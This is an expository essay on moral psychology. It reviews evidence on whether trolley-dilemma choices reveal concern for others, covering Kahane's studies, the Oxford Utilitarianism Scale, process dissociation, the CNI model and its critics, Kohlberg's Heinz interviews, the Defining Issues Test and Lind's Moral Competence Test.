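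Study 2, with 283 people, tested concern for strangers more directly. Participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus at work and said how much of it they would give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world. They also said how close they felt to people all over the world and whether they agreed with various forms of egoism. People who made sacrificial choices said they would give slightly less (a correlation of −.12), although they should have given more if those choices came from wanting to help as many people as possible. They also identified slightly less with humanity (−.10, not significant) and were a little more likely to agree that an action is irrational unless it serves one's own interests. When Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy, the negative links with giving and with identifying with humanity disappeared, but no positive links appeared.

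In four of the same study's eight dilemmas, the killing would also save the participant, who might, for example, have to smother their own baby to stop soldiers from finding everyone in hiding. Participants accepted sacrifice more often in these cases. Those high in psychopathy said they would be more likely to kill when their own lives depended on it, while those low in psychopathy made no such distinction. This difference appeared in what people predicted they would do, but not in what they thought right. Psychopathy also correlated more strongly with the predictions (.37) than with the moral judgements (.22). Paytas was therefore right to worry about the wording, and Bartels and Pizarro might have found a weaker link if they had asked what students ought to do.

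In Study 3, 190 people gave their views on practical questions, such as whether well-off Westerners must help poor people abroad and whether we should make sacrifices now for future generations. These views were unrelated to accepting sacrifice in the dilemmas, but they correlated at .49 with how much people would give from the imaginary bonus, so the questions were evidently measuring something. Psychopathy was also unrelated to accepting sacrifice this time, which surprised Kahane and colleagues and suggests that the link is not very stable.

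Someone might care about distant strangers but doubt that aid reaches them. So in Study 4, Kahane and colleagues gave 232 people stories that stated which option would do more good. In some, a character could spend money on a car or a phone, or give it to people in need. In others, a character could favour their own family or country, or help a larger number of strangers. People who accepted killing one to save several were no more likely to think that the characters should give up their comforts for strangers.

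Participants high in psychopathy were less inclined than others to think that people owe strangers such sacrifices, but more willing to say that a man should save an important peace negotiator instead of his own mother. Kahane and colleagues suggest that these participants were less attached to their families. If so, someone can give an answer that looks admirably impartial because they don't care much about anyone.

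Study 4 also included the only measure of real behaviour in the series. Participants could keep a bonus of up to a dollar or give some of it to a charity that saves lives in poor countries. They gave 36 cents on average, and 41% gave nothing. The amount they gave was unrelated to their answers to the sacrificial dilemmas, which fits the rest of the findings, but it was also unrelated to psychopathy and to the views they had just expressed about helping strangers. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the sum may have been too small to matter to anyone. Another explanation may be that questionnaires about concern predict generosity poorly, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to replace the trolley question with a better questionnaire.

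### What a small correlation says about one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The correlation of .29 in Study 1 therefore corresponds to about 8% of the variation, and the −.14 to about 2%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a participant who accepted sacrifice more readily than most had about a 59% chance of also being above average in psychopathy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Bartels and Pizarro's correlation of .38 would raise that chance to about 62%. These odds are too close to even to use in choosing a hospital administrator.

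Seriously callous people are even harder to identify by their choice, because there are fewer of them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are callous. Seventy of them accept sacrifice, as do 405 of the other 900. The callous people are much more likely to accept sacrifice, but they make up only about 15% of those who do. This is Paytas's main point against reading too much into the correlation.

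The studies that found no relationship had samples of 190 to 283 people, so each was more likely to miss a true correlation of .1 than to detect it. Kahane and colleagues accept that a larger study might find some link between sacrificial choices and impartial concern, though they think a robust one is extremely unlikely.

A more important limit is that they were looking for utilitarian concern, which is very demanding because it extends equally to strangers on other continents. Ana could want as many of the six people in front of her as possible to live, and still buy a new phone instead of giving the money away. Kahane (2015) allows for people like her in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, where he says that ordinary morality already treats saving more lives as better than saving fewer, without requiring anyone to be impartial between their children and strangers. He thinks most people who accept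 sacrifice are probably weighing ordinary moral reasons against each other.

Some dilemmas offer further reasons to sacrifice the victim that have nothing to do with the greater good. The victim may be about to die anyway, or may be the source of the danger. In the submarine dilemma, a respondent might choose to shoot the injured crewman because he will probably not survive, because five is more than one, or because the captain would like to live, and the recorded answer would be the same in each case.

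The four studies support the conclusion that the choice gives very little information about whether the decider is concerned for human life. They do not show that people who accept sacrifice lack concern for the victims or for the people they save. Conway and his colleagues argue that sacrificial judgements partly reflect concern about outcomes, which researchers can detect once they separate it from tolerance of harm.

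### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

In March 2017, disability activists stopped the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer from speaking online to a student club in Canada. They objected to his support for the infanticide of severely disabled babies. The club existed because his arguments for giving to charity had inspired its founders. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, use this episode to show that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It demands great sacrifices for strangers, and it also permits harming innocent people when that does more good, which is the only departure that trolley cases test.

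The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is a short list of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One part measures "instrumental harm". A typical item says that harming one innocent person is right when there is no other way to help several. The other part measures "impartial beneficence". One of its items says that it is wrong to keep money one does not really need when it could go to causes that help others a great deal.

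The researchers began with 94 candidate statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, how well each would distinguish utilitarians from everyone else. They then gave the remaining 77 to 960 people and used factor analysis, which groups statements that a person tends to answer similarly. Statements about harming some people to help more formed one group, and statements about impartial helping formed another.

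In the general public, the two parts, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, were independent of each other. People who had more empathic concern, and people who identified more with humanity, scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with stronger psychopathic traits were more accepting of instrumental harm. Carl and Ana might both agree that killing one person to save several is right, but an examiner could learn more about how they differ by asking what they think they owe to strangers.

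Moral philosophers were different. When Kahane and colleagues gave the scale to graduate students and academics in the field, scores on the two parts were closely correlated. Presumably many of them either accepted or rejected a theory that implies both. So the sacrificial choice may be fairly good evidence of impartial concern in someone who has spent years working out a moral theory, even though it is poor evidence in everyone else. A tester therefore needs to know something about the person before interpreting their answer.

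The scale has an obvious weakness as a test of concern, because it records what people say about morality. People can agree that it is wrong to keep spare money without giving any away, and someone who wanted to look caring could easily guess which answers to give. Its developers intended it for research on moral outlooks, where people have less reason to pretend than in an interview for a job with power over other people's lives.

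### Real mice and imaginary trolleys

Everyone in these studies knew that no one would die. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) tested whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas would predict what they did when the harm seemed real. In it, 208 students in Belgium first answered ten hypothetical dilemmas and a set of personality questionnaires.

These answers are some of the clearest evidence that people reach the same choice by different routes. Accepting sacrifice correlated at .24 with primary psychopathy and at .23 with need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking. The two traits were almost unrelated, so these were mostly different students. Nobody could have told from a student's acceptance of sacrifice alone whether the student was callous, thoughtful, both or neither.

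One or two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer and stood back. The machine never actually shocked any mice, and another experimenter explained this immediately afterwards. A separate group of 83 students only read about the set-up and said what they would do.

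Students who read about the mice were twice as likely not to press the button as students who faced them. The answers to the earlier dilemmas did not predict who would press it, though they did predict some of the students' thoughts and feelings about the decision. According to the British Psychological Society article *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*, psychopathy and need for cognition did not predict the decision either.

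Critics disputed how much this shows. Bialek (2019) rejected the suggestion that hypothetical dilemmas tell us next to nothing. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had compared hypothetical and real versions several years earlier. Shocking mice also differs from killing people, so a student who would never kill one person to save five might, without inconsistency, have no objection to giving one mouse a painful shock to spare five others. A single button press is also a crude measure, because it cannot distinguish a student who was certain from one who changed their mind in the nineteenth second.

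*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), a later study, replaced the mice with people. Participants again began with imaginary cases. Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, by one of the researchers, describes a general who must decide whether to bomb a terrorist hideout although the bomb will also hit a nearby kindergarten. Two weeks later, the participants had to decide for real whether to give electric shocks to one person to spare several others. Their hypothetical answers partly predicted their real ones. That makes sense if people are fairly consistent about similar cases, and it suggests that the mouse study failed to find a link partly because shocking mice is so unlike killing people.

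Even a perfect prediction of someone's choice would not tell us the motive for it. Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, a press release about the mouse study, said that people focus more on outcomes and less on principles when a decision is real. The higher rate of pressing the button cannot establish that, because one student might have pressed it to reduce the total pain and another because it felt unbearable to stand idle for 20 seconds while an experimenter watched. Bostyn and his co-authors evidently saw this problem, because they asked every student afterwards to explain the decision.

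### What a refusal shows

Refusal is also only weak evidence that a person is caring, because the correlation in these findings is equally weak in both directions. In the imaginary group of a thousand, 525 people refuse, and 30 of them are callous. Knowing that someone refused would therefore lower the chance that they are callous only from 10% to about 6%.

A person can also be free of callousness without being concerned for life. People can refuse because they fear blame, because they dislike acting at all, or because they cannot picture themselves pushing anyone, as Paytas noted. In Study 1, people who refused had only marginally more empathic concern than people who accepted sacrifice, and when psychopathy and empathic concern were both used to predict how wrong the sacrifices seemed, only psychopathy mattered. Observers often trust a person who refuses more than one who accepts, but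 when Kahane and colleagues offered their participants a real dollar, the people who had refused to push did not give away a measurably larger share of it.

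## Measuring concern for outcomes and for norms separately from the choice

Someone who pushes the man in Footbridge may have strong concern for the five or only a weak aversion to killing one. More dilemmas of the same kind will not show which is true, because the harmful act in each of them saves more people than it kills.

A researcher can distinguish concern for the five from indifference to killing by changing the case. Suppose the trolley is rolling so slowly that it would only bruise the five, but the fall would still kill the man. Someone who pushed to save the five no longer has a reason to, but someone who does not mind killing may still push.

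Refusals to push the man need a different change to the dilemma, because people may refuse out of regard for him or because they dislike taking any action. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a version in which the man is already falling into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it, and the decider can save him by grabbing his arm. The five survive if the decider does nothing. People who refused to push out of regard for the man would be expected to grab his arm, and people who dislike acting to do nothing.

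### Process dissociation

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) used the first kind of change. It adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research, to pairs of moral dilemmas. In one dilemma of each pair, the harm prevents a greater harm, and in the other it does not. For example, people hiding from soldiers might have to smother a crying baby to stop the soldiers from finding and killing everyone. In the matching dilemma, the soldiers might only want to take their food. *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking*, a recent study that used the method, had participants answer ten dilemmas of each type.

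The method turns the answers into two numbers:

- U = P(reject harm when it does not pay) − P(reject harm when it pays)
- D = P(reject harm when it pays) / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's answers depend on whether the harm does any good. D measures how often the person rejects harm among the answers that outcomes do not account for, so its formula divides by 1 − U.

Imagine two people who each accept six of the ten harmful actions whose benefits outweigh the harm and reject four. The first also rejects nine of the ten whose benefits do not outweigh the harm, so U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and D is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The second rejects only five of those, so U is 0.1 and D is about 0.44. An ordinary trolley questionnaire would give them the same score. Process dissociation shows that the first person is far more responsive to outcomes and also more averse to harm, and that the second will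 often harm someone for little benefit.

Conway and Gawronski also tested whether U and D can change independently. Doing another mental task while answering lowered participants' U scores but did not change their D scores. When the researchers tried to increase participants' empathy, D rose and U did not change. In an ordinary trolley study, both groups would have accepted fewer sacrifices, and the results would not have shown that their reasons differed.

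The letters stand for "utilitarian" and "deontological", but Conway et al. (2024) say in *Is it fair to kill one to save five* that the two numbers describe patterns of responding, not philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms.

One weakness of process dissociation for judging deciders is that acting means harming someone in all its dilemmas, so a person can reject every harm by always declining to act. Dora, who refuses because she would rather not get involved, would get a D score of 1, the same as someone who always refused because killing horrified them.

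### The CNI model

Gawronski, Conway and three colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to deal with this problem. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Participants answer four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, the participant directs a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a rare and very contagious virus.

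1. The virus kills old people and children. A drug would stop it from spreading, but the side effects would kill the student, who would otherwise survive. Should the director give her the drug?
2. The drug would still kill the student, but the virus only gives other people severe stomach cramps.
3. The virus gives other people cramps but will kill the student unless she goes home for special treatment. Taking her out of quarantine could spread it. Should the director send her home?
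4. The student again needs to go home to survive, but the virus kills old people and children.

The scenario is based on Kent Brantly, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Liberia in 2014 and returned home for treatment while Americans argued about whether to let him in. In the first two versions, a norm against killing forbids acting, and in the last two, a norm of saving lives requires it. Acting does more good than harm in versions 1 and 3, and more harm than good in 2 and 4. Version 1 has the same pattern as a trolley dilemma.

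Ana, who wants as many people as possible to live, would act only in versions 1 and 3. Carl would act in all four if he is as ready to act here as he was at the lever. Dora would act in none. Someone who always protects the student would refuse the drug in versions 1 and 2 and send her home in versions 3 and 4. The CNI model describes everyone's answers as a mixture of these four patterns.

It treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person answers as Ana would. Otherwise, the person protects the student with probability N. If neither applies, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The chance of acting for neither of the first two reasons is therefore b = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

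The table gives the chance of acting in each version for two imaginary respondents. Respondent A has C = N = I = 0.5. Respondent B has C = N = 0.1 and I = 0.35.

| Version | Chance of acting | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | C + b | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| 2. Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | b | 12.5% | 52.7% |
| 3. Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + b | 87.5% | 71.7% |
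| 4. Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)N + b | 37.5% | 61.7% |

A and B both act in about 63% of cases with the trolley pattern, so a trolley questionnaire could not distinguish them. But when killing would not prevent a greater harm, as when a student would be killed to prevent stomach cramps, A acts in one case in eight and B in more than half.

Researchers work backward, counting how often people act in each version and finding the values of C, N and I that best fit those counts. Because there are four equations and only three unknowns, they can also test the model. Row 1 minus row 2 should equal C, and so should row 3 minus row 4. If the two results are far apart, the model does not fit.

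Separating sensitivity to norms (N) from general reluctance to act (I) can change what researchers conclude. In two studies using the CNI model, distracting participants with another task made them more reluctant to act but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. Conway and Gawronski, using process dissociation, had found that the same kind of distraction lowered U, the measure of concern for outcomes. Gawronski and Ng think process dissociation can distort U because it does not account for general reluctance to act.

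### Psychopathy and moral identity

Kahane and his colleagues had found that people who accept sacrifice show no special concern for strangers. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) responded in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, using process dissociation to measure concern for outcomes (U) separately from concern for norms (D). People with more antisocial traits, including psychopathy, had much lower D scores and somewhat lower U scores. The lower U scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that callous people accept sacrifice because they want to save more lives.

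In Conway and Kahane's exchange, Conway says that people with strong psychopathic traits seize on almost any excuse to hurt someone. That seems too strong a claim to base on a difference between averages, but their lower scores for concern about both outcomes and norms look more like indifference than concern for the greater good.

By contrast, people who scored high on moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to their view of themselves, were both more averse to sacrificial harm and more responsive to outcomes. In a trolley dilemma, aversion to harm favours refusal and responsiveness to outcomes favours sacrifice, so the two can cancel out. Conway reports that most of these findings disappeared when researchers looked only at ordinary sacrificial choices.

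Reynolds and Conway (2018) studied the dislike of seeing other people suffer, which is closer to concern itself. Conway reports that people with a stronger dislike scored higher on both tendencies. This complicates the popular theory that feelings lead people to refuse to sacrifice the one and calculation leads them to agree, because a person who hates to see suffering has reason both to spare the one and to save the five.

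Conway and colleagues concluded that sacrificial judgements reflect genuine moral concern in both philosophers and ordinary people. For philosophers, they relied on the survey in which consequentialists accepted sacrifice more often than other philosophers did. The philosopher Nick Byrd later found a similar pattern in two studies. These results suggest that some philosophers choose in line with a theory, but not that they care more about the people on the tracks. The evidence about ordinary people concerns U (responsiveness to outcomes), which is only one influence on the choice. So responsiveness to outcomes could go with moral concern, as Conway and colleagues concluded, even if Kahane and colleagues are right that the choice does not reveal that concern.

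CNI studies show a similar pattern for psychopathy, but the result for consequences is less certain. Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants, many of them by Gawronski's own group. Combining the studies that measured psychopathy, they found correlations of −.45 with N, −.15 with C and −.16 with I. The link with N was consistent across studies. The link with C was absent in several, including studies with samples from China, Poland, Britain and the United States.

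The Chinese study, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2020), tested 869 students and compared the 174 who scored highest on psychopathy with the 188 who scored lowest. Each student answered six dilemmas of each type. The students' average rates of acting, in percent, were as follows:

| Version | Low psychopathy | High psychopathy |
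|---|---|---|
| 1. Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | 41% | 50% |
| 2. Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | 26% | 36% |
| 3. Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | 75% | 65% |
| 4. Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | 60% | 54% |

Students high in psychopathy were also more willing to act when the harm outweighed the benefit, and less willing to save someone when a norm required it, so the first row alone is not enough to show that they were more utilitarian. Applying the model's equations to these percentages gives an N of about 0.40 for the low group and 0.19 for the high group. C is about 0.15 and 0.13, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model also fits well here, since the two subtractions that should both give C come to 15 percentage points each in the low group.

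Li and colleagues found no difference in I either. When they used process dissociation, the high group had lower D scores but about the same U scores. They suggest their results for C may differ from those of earlier American studies because of cultural differences or because they used a different psychopathy questionnaire.

Research on the separate parts of psychopathy makes N look more relevant to concern. In one American study, psychopathy's link with N came mainly from callousness, lack of remorse, lying and manipulation, and less from impulsiveness and a history of delinquency. In another study, some participants said what they found acceptable, and others said what society would find acceptable. People high in psychopathy differed from others on C mainly because they had a different idea of what society accepts. A low C score may therefore come partly from misjudging other people's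 standards.

These correlations are still weak evidence about any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, someone with a below-average N score has about a 65% chance of being above average in psychopathy. For someone with a below-average C score, the chance is about 55%.

### How stable the scores are

C and N would be of little use for judging people if they changed from week to week. In a study of 195 American online workers who answered twice, a month apart, the correlation between their scores was .81 for C, .84 for N and only .41 for I. So C and N seem to measure something fairly lasting, but a tester should be cautious about using I to call anyone generally reluctant to act.

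The scores also depend on how researchers word the question. When participants say what they would do, they are less sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act than when they say what is acceptable. In ordinary trolley dilemmas these effects work against each other, so a researcher could easily miss them.

A good test for selecting people needs more than stable scores. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed measures of life-and-death decision-making with fields such as medicine and the military in mind. They judged only two to be psychometrically sound, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a questionnaire about moral reasoning called the Defining Issues Test. They thought even those were too narrow to serve as a gold standard.

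### The dispute over the CNI model

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin criticised the CNI model in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020). Gawronski and Ng describe and answer these objections, conceding more on some than on others.

Baron and Goodwin found that participants often disagreed with the researchers about which option a norm favoured and which had better consequences. For example, a participant who thought that severe cramps could kill frail patients would see a large benefit in giving the drug in version 2, and might give it out of concern for those patients. The model would count her answer as one that neither consequences nor norms could explain.

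Gawronski and his colleagues reply that C and N do not depend on what participants think about costs or norms. They distinguish rule-following answers, which people reach by considering a rule, from rule-conforming answers, which merely match it. The model measures only rule-conforming answers. They also found that people's answers changed as expected across the versions of every scenario except one about an abduction, which they now recommend leaving out.

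That check shows that the scenarios work on average, but not that every participant reads them as intended. In the Chinese results, even students low in psychopathy accepted the harmful act in 26% of cases where it did more harm than good. Ordinary students are unlikely to be that willing to hurt people for so little. Some probably misread the dilemmas, disagreed about whether the harm outweighed the benefit, or answered carelessly. Someone who answered at random would get a C and N of about 0 and an I of about 0.5, so the scores don't distinguish random answers from indifference to outcomes and norms.

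Another objection is that the model puts consequences before norms, although the reverse order would fit the data equally well. For Respondent A, reversing the order changes C from 0.5 to 0.67 and N from 0.5 to 0.25, even though A's answers are the same. Baron and Goodwin claimed that changing the order could reverse a study's findings. Gawronski and his colleagues reply that this claim came from a different model, and that all their original results held when they reversed C and N in their own. This is a good defence of comparisons between groups, but A's scores still don't show that A gives outcomes and norms equal weight.

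Baron and Goodwin also object that the model relies on what they call "perverse responses", in which people act when consequences and norms both favour inaction, or do nothing when both favour action. Gawronski and Ng think scientists should not call participants' moral opinions perverse. Some people see harm caused by action as worse than harm caused by inaction, and others may not care about morality. But Gawronski and Ng accept that the model estimates I entirely from these responses, so it cannot estimate I reliably for someone who never gives one. If C is 1, 1 − C is zero, and N and I disappear from all four equations.

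Other critics say that the model treats killing and failing to save too much alike. This would be a problem for testing Ben, who refuses to kill but could think, like Foot, that the duty to aid is less strict. He would refuse to give the lethal drug in versions 1 and 2. He would send the student home in version 3, when other people risk only cramps, but might keep her in quarantine in version 4 to protect the old people and children. His answers are consistent, but no values of C, N and I produce them. The closest fit is C = 1/3, N = 1/2 and I = 1. With these values, the model predicts that Ben would give the lethal drug in a third of trolley-pattern cases, although he never would.

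Gawronski and Ng reply that the I score already captures the difference between the two kinds of norm, because people who always prefer inaction obey norms against harming but ignore norms that require helping. But this would make Ben's moral principle look like a general reluctance to act. Researchers who let participants skip dilemmas could estimate separate N scores for the two kinds of norm, and they found that norms requiring action had more influence than norms forbidding it. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option caused this result, because a large body of earlier evidence supports the opposite. They also worry that skipping makes C and N harder to measure reliably, since norms and consequences conflicted in 74% of the skipped dilemmas. Even so, they say the concern about the two kinds of norm deserves serious attention, and they are working on a new statistical method.

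### Does sensitivity to consequences amount to caring?

Suppose the hospital pays Carl a bonus for every patient who survives. He would act in versions 1 and 3 and refuse in versions 2 and 4, as Ana would, so his C score would be 1. Like Kant's shopkeeper, he would be acting out of self-interest. The distinction between conforming to a rule and following it may protect the CNI model from Baron and Goodwin's first objection, but it also means that we cannot tell from a high C score why someone responded to consequences.

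Survey participants gain nothing when imaginary people survive, so a high C score may still be some evidence of concern. If it is, people who care more about others should tend to have higher C scores. The results are mixed. In four American studies, people with more empathic concern had higher N scores, but not reliably higher C scores. People who said on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale that we should help everyone impartially did not have higher C scores either. People with a stronger moral identity had higher C and N scores, but moral identity measures how much people want to be moral. That sounds more like Eve, who wants to do whatever is right, than like Ana, who wants the five to live. The best evidence that responsiveness to outcomes reflects caring is probably Reynolds and Conway's finding about people who dislike seeing others suffer.

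A caring person can also get a low C score. In four British experiments, participants became less sensitive to consequences when the dilemmas said an outcome "might" happen rather than "will" happen. They may have cared just as much about the people at risk but seen less reason to harm someone for an uncertain benefit.

N may reveal more about concern than its name suggests. It measures whether people avoid harming the person in front of them and help that person when they can. Gawronski and Ng think empathic concern may be central to it. But someone could protect the student out of sympathy or because a rule requires it. In version 4, protecting her also puts many other people's lives at risk. A high N score could therefore come from caring deeply about one person and giving little thought to the rest.

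Low scores on both C and N are more informative, if the person paid attention and understood the dilemmas. Such a person's answers hardly depend on how many people will die or on what will happen to the student. It is hard to see how someone who cared about any of these people could answer that way.

Two studies compared the scores with real behaviour. Participants predicted 70 coin flips and reported how many they had got right, so they could lie without anyone being able to prove it. In the first study, the three with the best results each received $50. In the second, every reported success earned ten cents for a charity of the participant's choice. People with higher N scores cheated less in both studies. The researchers expected people with higher C scores to cheat more for charity, since the lies would do some good, but they found no link. N therefore predicted honesty in a situation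 quite unlike a sacrificial dilemma, but neither study tested whether the scores predict what people do when lives are at stake.

The researchers in these experiments also had no reason to worry that participants were trying to pass a test. Gawronski and Ng think CNI dilemmas should be harder to fake than other measures, because it is less obvious which answers are desirable. The desirable answer is less obvious in versions 1 and 4, where norms and consequences conflict, but not in versions 2 and 3. Suppose an indifferent person always refuses to kill the student over stomach cramps, always sends her home when others risk only cramps, and flips a coin in the other two versions. The equations would give this person a C of 0.5 and an N of 1.

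## Testing whether someone is applying a principle

A high N score in the CNI model can come from sympathy as well as from principle, so other psychologists have tested for principle more directly. Some score the reasons people give, some check whether people judge arguments fairly, and some change a detail of the case that should make no difference.

### Heinz and the stolen drug

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying, and only one drug might save her. The druggist who discovered it paid $200 for the ingredients and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about $1,000, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

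Kohlberg gave no marks for yes or no. He scored the reasons, because, as SUNY Cortland's *Kohlberg's Ideas of Moral Reasoning* explains, the choices people make in such dilemmas are not always clearly right. He sorted the reasons into six stages on three levels. At Stage 1, according to BMCC's *Kohlberg’s Theory of Moral Development* (2021), children usually say that Heinz was wrong, and when the interviewer asks why, they say that people who steal get punished. A child who thinks Heinz did nothing wrong because nobody will punish him is also at Stage 1. The same is possible at higher stages, as these sample answers illustrate:

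| Stage | Heinz should steal | Heinz should not steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment | He offered to pay, so he won't get into trouble. | He'll go to prison. |
| 3. Being a good person in others' eyes | A good husband protects his wife. | His family would be ashamed to have a thief in it. |
| 5. Rights and the purpose of laws | Property laws exist to serve people, so the right to life comes first. | Nobody's rights are safe if people break the law whenever they are desperate. |

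The interviewer then asks further questions. In a copy of the interview published by Centropa, an educational organisation, these include whether it matters that Heinz loves his wife, and whether he should steal for a stranger or a pet. Someone who said that life comes before property has to agree that Heinz should steal for the stranger too, or explain why not, but this doesn't follow from saying that a good husband protects his wife. The answers probably reveal more about principle than the stages do, because they show whether people stand by their reason when it leads to a conclusion they had not expected.

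Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scoring undervalued care. She compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought that Heinz should not steal, but that his wife should not die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money or talk to the druggist again, because if he stole the drug and went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her. Amy scored about a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale.

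Gilligan thought Jake was deciding which of two rights came first, while Amy was answering a different question, which was how these people could look after one another. Like Hursthouse's virtuous person, Amy also looked for another way out, but she lost marks for it under Kohlberg's scoring.

Gilligan's criticism of the test doesn't depend on a difference between the sexes. Anyone who reasons mainly about particular people and their needs is likely to get a lower score than someone who reasons about rights, even if the first person cares more about the dying woman. Many readers took Gilligan to be saying that the test was unfair to girls and women, but Lawrence Walker, who reviewed the studies in 1984, found few differences between the scores of the two sexes.

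### Answering as someone else

Scoring interviews takes trained people a long time, so Kohlberg's former student James Rest designed a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. Participants read dilemmas, including Heinz's, then rate and rank considerations that might bear on each. Western Sydney University's *What is the P score* describes the P-score as the percentage of a participant's preferences that goes to considerations from Stages 5 and 6. Kohlberg supported the project but compared it to alchemy, because a multiple-choice measure of moral judgement seemed too good to be true.

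His doubts were reasonable, because people can recognise a good reason that they would not have thought of themselves. In 1983 Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone gave the test to left-wing, moderate and right-wing students. The left-wing students had the highest scores. The students then took the test again, answering as a political radical or a conservative would. Moderate and right-wing students who answered as a radical raised their scores.

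This was hard to explain under Kohlberg's theory, which treats the stages as a sequence in which people cannot use reasoning they have not yet developed. The right-wing students could evidently recognise Stage 5 considerations but preferred others. Emler and his colleagues concluded that differences in moral reasoning among adults are largely differences in political outlook.

Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tested the idea in a different political culture. He had 75 politically active students and graduates complete a measure of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from an opposing one. He also read his results as support for Emler. But *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores*, a study of 115 students, suggests that one later finding of political bias came from the seven-point scale its researchers used to measure politics rather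 than from a flaw in the test.

Even if the test has no political slant, examiners should worry about what the students did. They could get a higher score without changing their minds, just by guessing what sort of person would say the things on the list, and a job candidate could do the same.

Clever people may also have an advantage. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, studied adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. On the test, these teenagers outscored both their peers and college freshmen four or five years older. They may have better moral judgement, but it seems at least as likely that they are better readers, who notice that "what values should govern how people treat each other" sounds more impressive than "will Heinz go to jail".

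An interview is harder to fake, since the person has to give reasons and then answer questions about the stranger and the pet. But it favours fluent people even more. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest, could still give a good moral argument for them if he had read some philosophy.

### Lind's test of fairness to arguments

The German psychologist Georg Lind thought that moral competence shows in how people treat arguments against their own opinion. In his Moral Competence Test, participants read two stories. In one, workers break into their company's offices to find proof that the managers have been listening in on them. In the other, a doctor gives a fatal dose to a dying woman who has begged for it. Participants say whether they agree with each decision, then rate six arguments for it and six against on a scale from −4 to +4. Each set of six has one argument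 for each of Kohlberg's stages.

Lind called the result the C-score, but "Lind score" avoids confusion with the CNI model's C. It is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the quality of the arguments explains:

Lind score = 100 × (variation explained by quality) / (total variation)

A simplified example needs only four arguments. Grace and Frank both think that the doctor was right.

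| Argument | Grace's rating | Frank's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good argument for their own side | 3 | 3 |
| Poor argument for their own side | −1 | 3 |
| Good argument for the other side | 2 | −3 |
| Poor argument for the other side | −2 | −2 |

Grace's average rating is 0.5. Her four ratings differ from it by 2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −2.5. Her total variation, the sum of the squares of these differences, is 17.

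We can find how much of this comes from quality by replacing each rating with her average for arguments of that quality, which is 2.5 for good arguments and −1.5 for poor ones. Both averages are 2 away from 0.5, so the four squared differences add up to 16. Her Lind score is 16/17, or about 94%.

Frank's average rating is 0.25 and his total variation is 30.75. He gives good arguments an average of 0 and poor ones an average of 0.5, so quality accounts for only 0.25 of the 30.75, and his Lind score is about 1%. The side an argument supports explains about 98% of the variation in his ratings. A tester who recorded only Grace's and Frank's opinions of the doctor's action, or only their ratings of the best argument for it, could not tell the two apart.

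The Lind score should be harder than the P-score to raise by playing a political role. Someone who agrees with everything a radical might say and rejects everything else will rate arguments as Frank does. Lind held that people cannot fake a higher score, because they would have to recognise good arguments on both sides, which is the ability he wanted to measure. But people who have this ability may not use it. Frank might be able to give Grace's answers if he were applying for a job, and go back to his own way of thinking once he got it.

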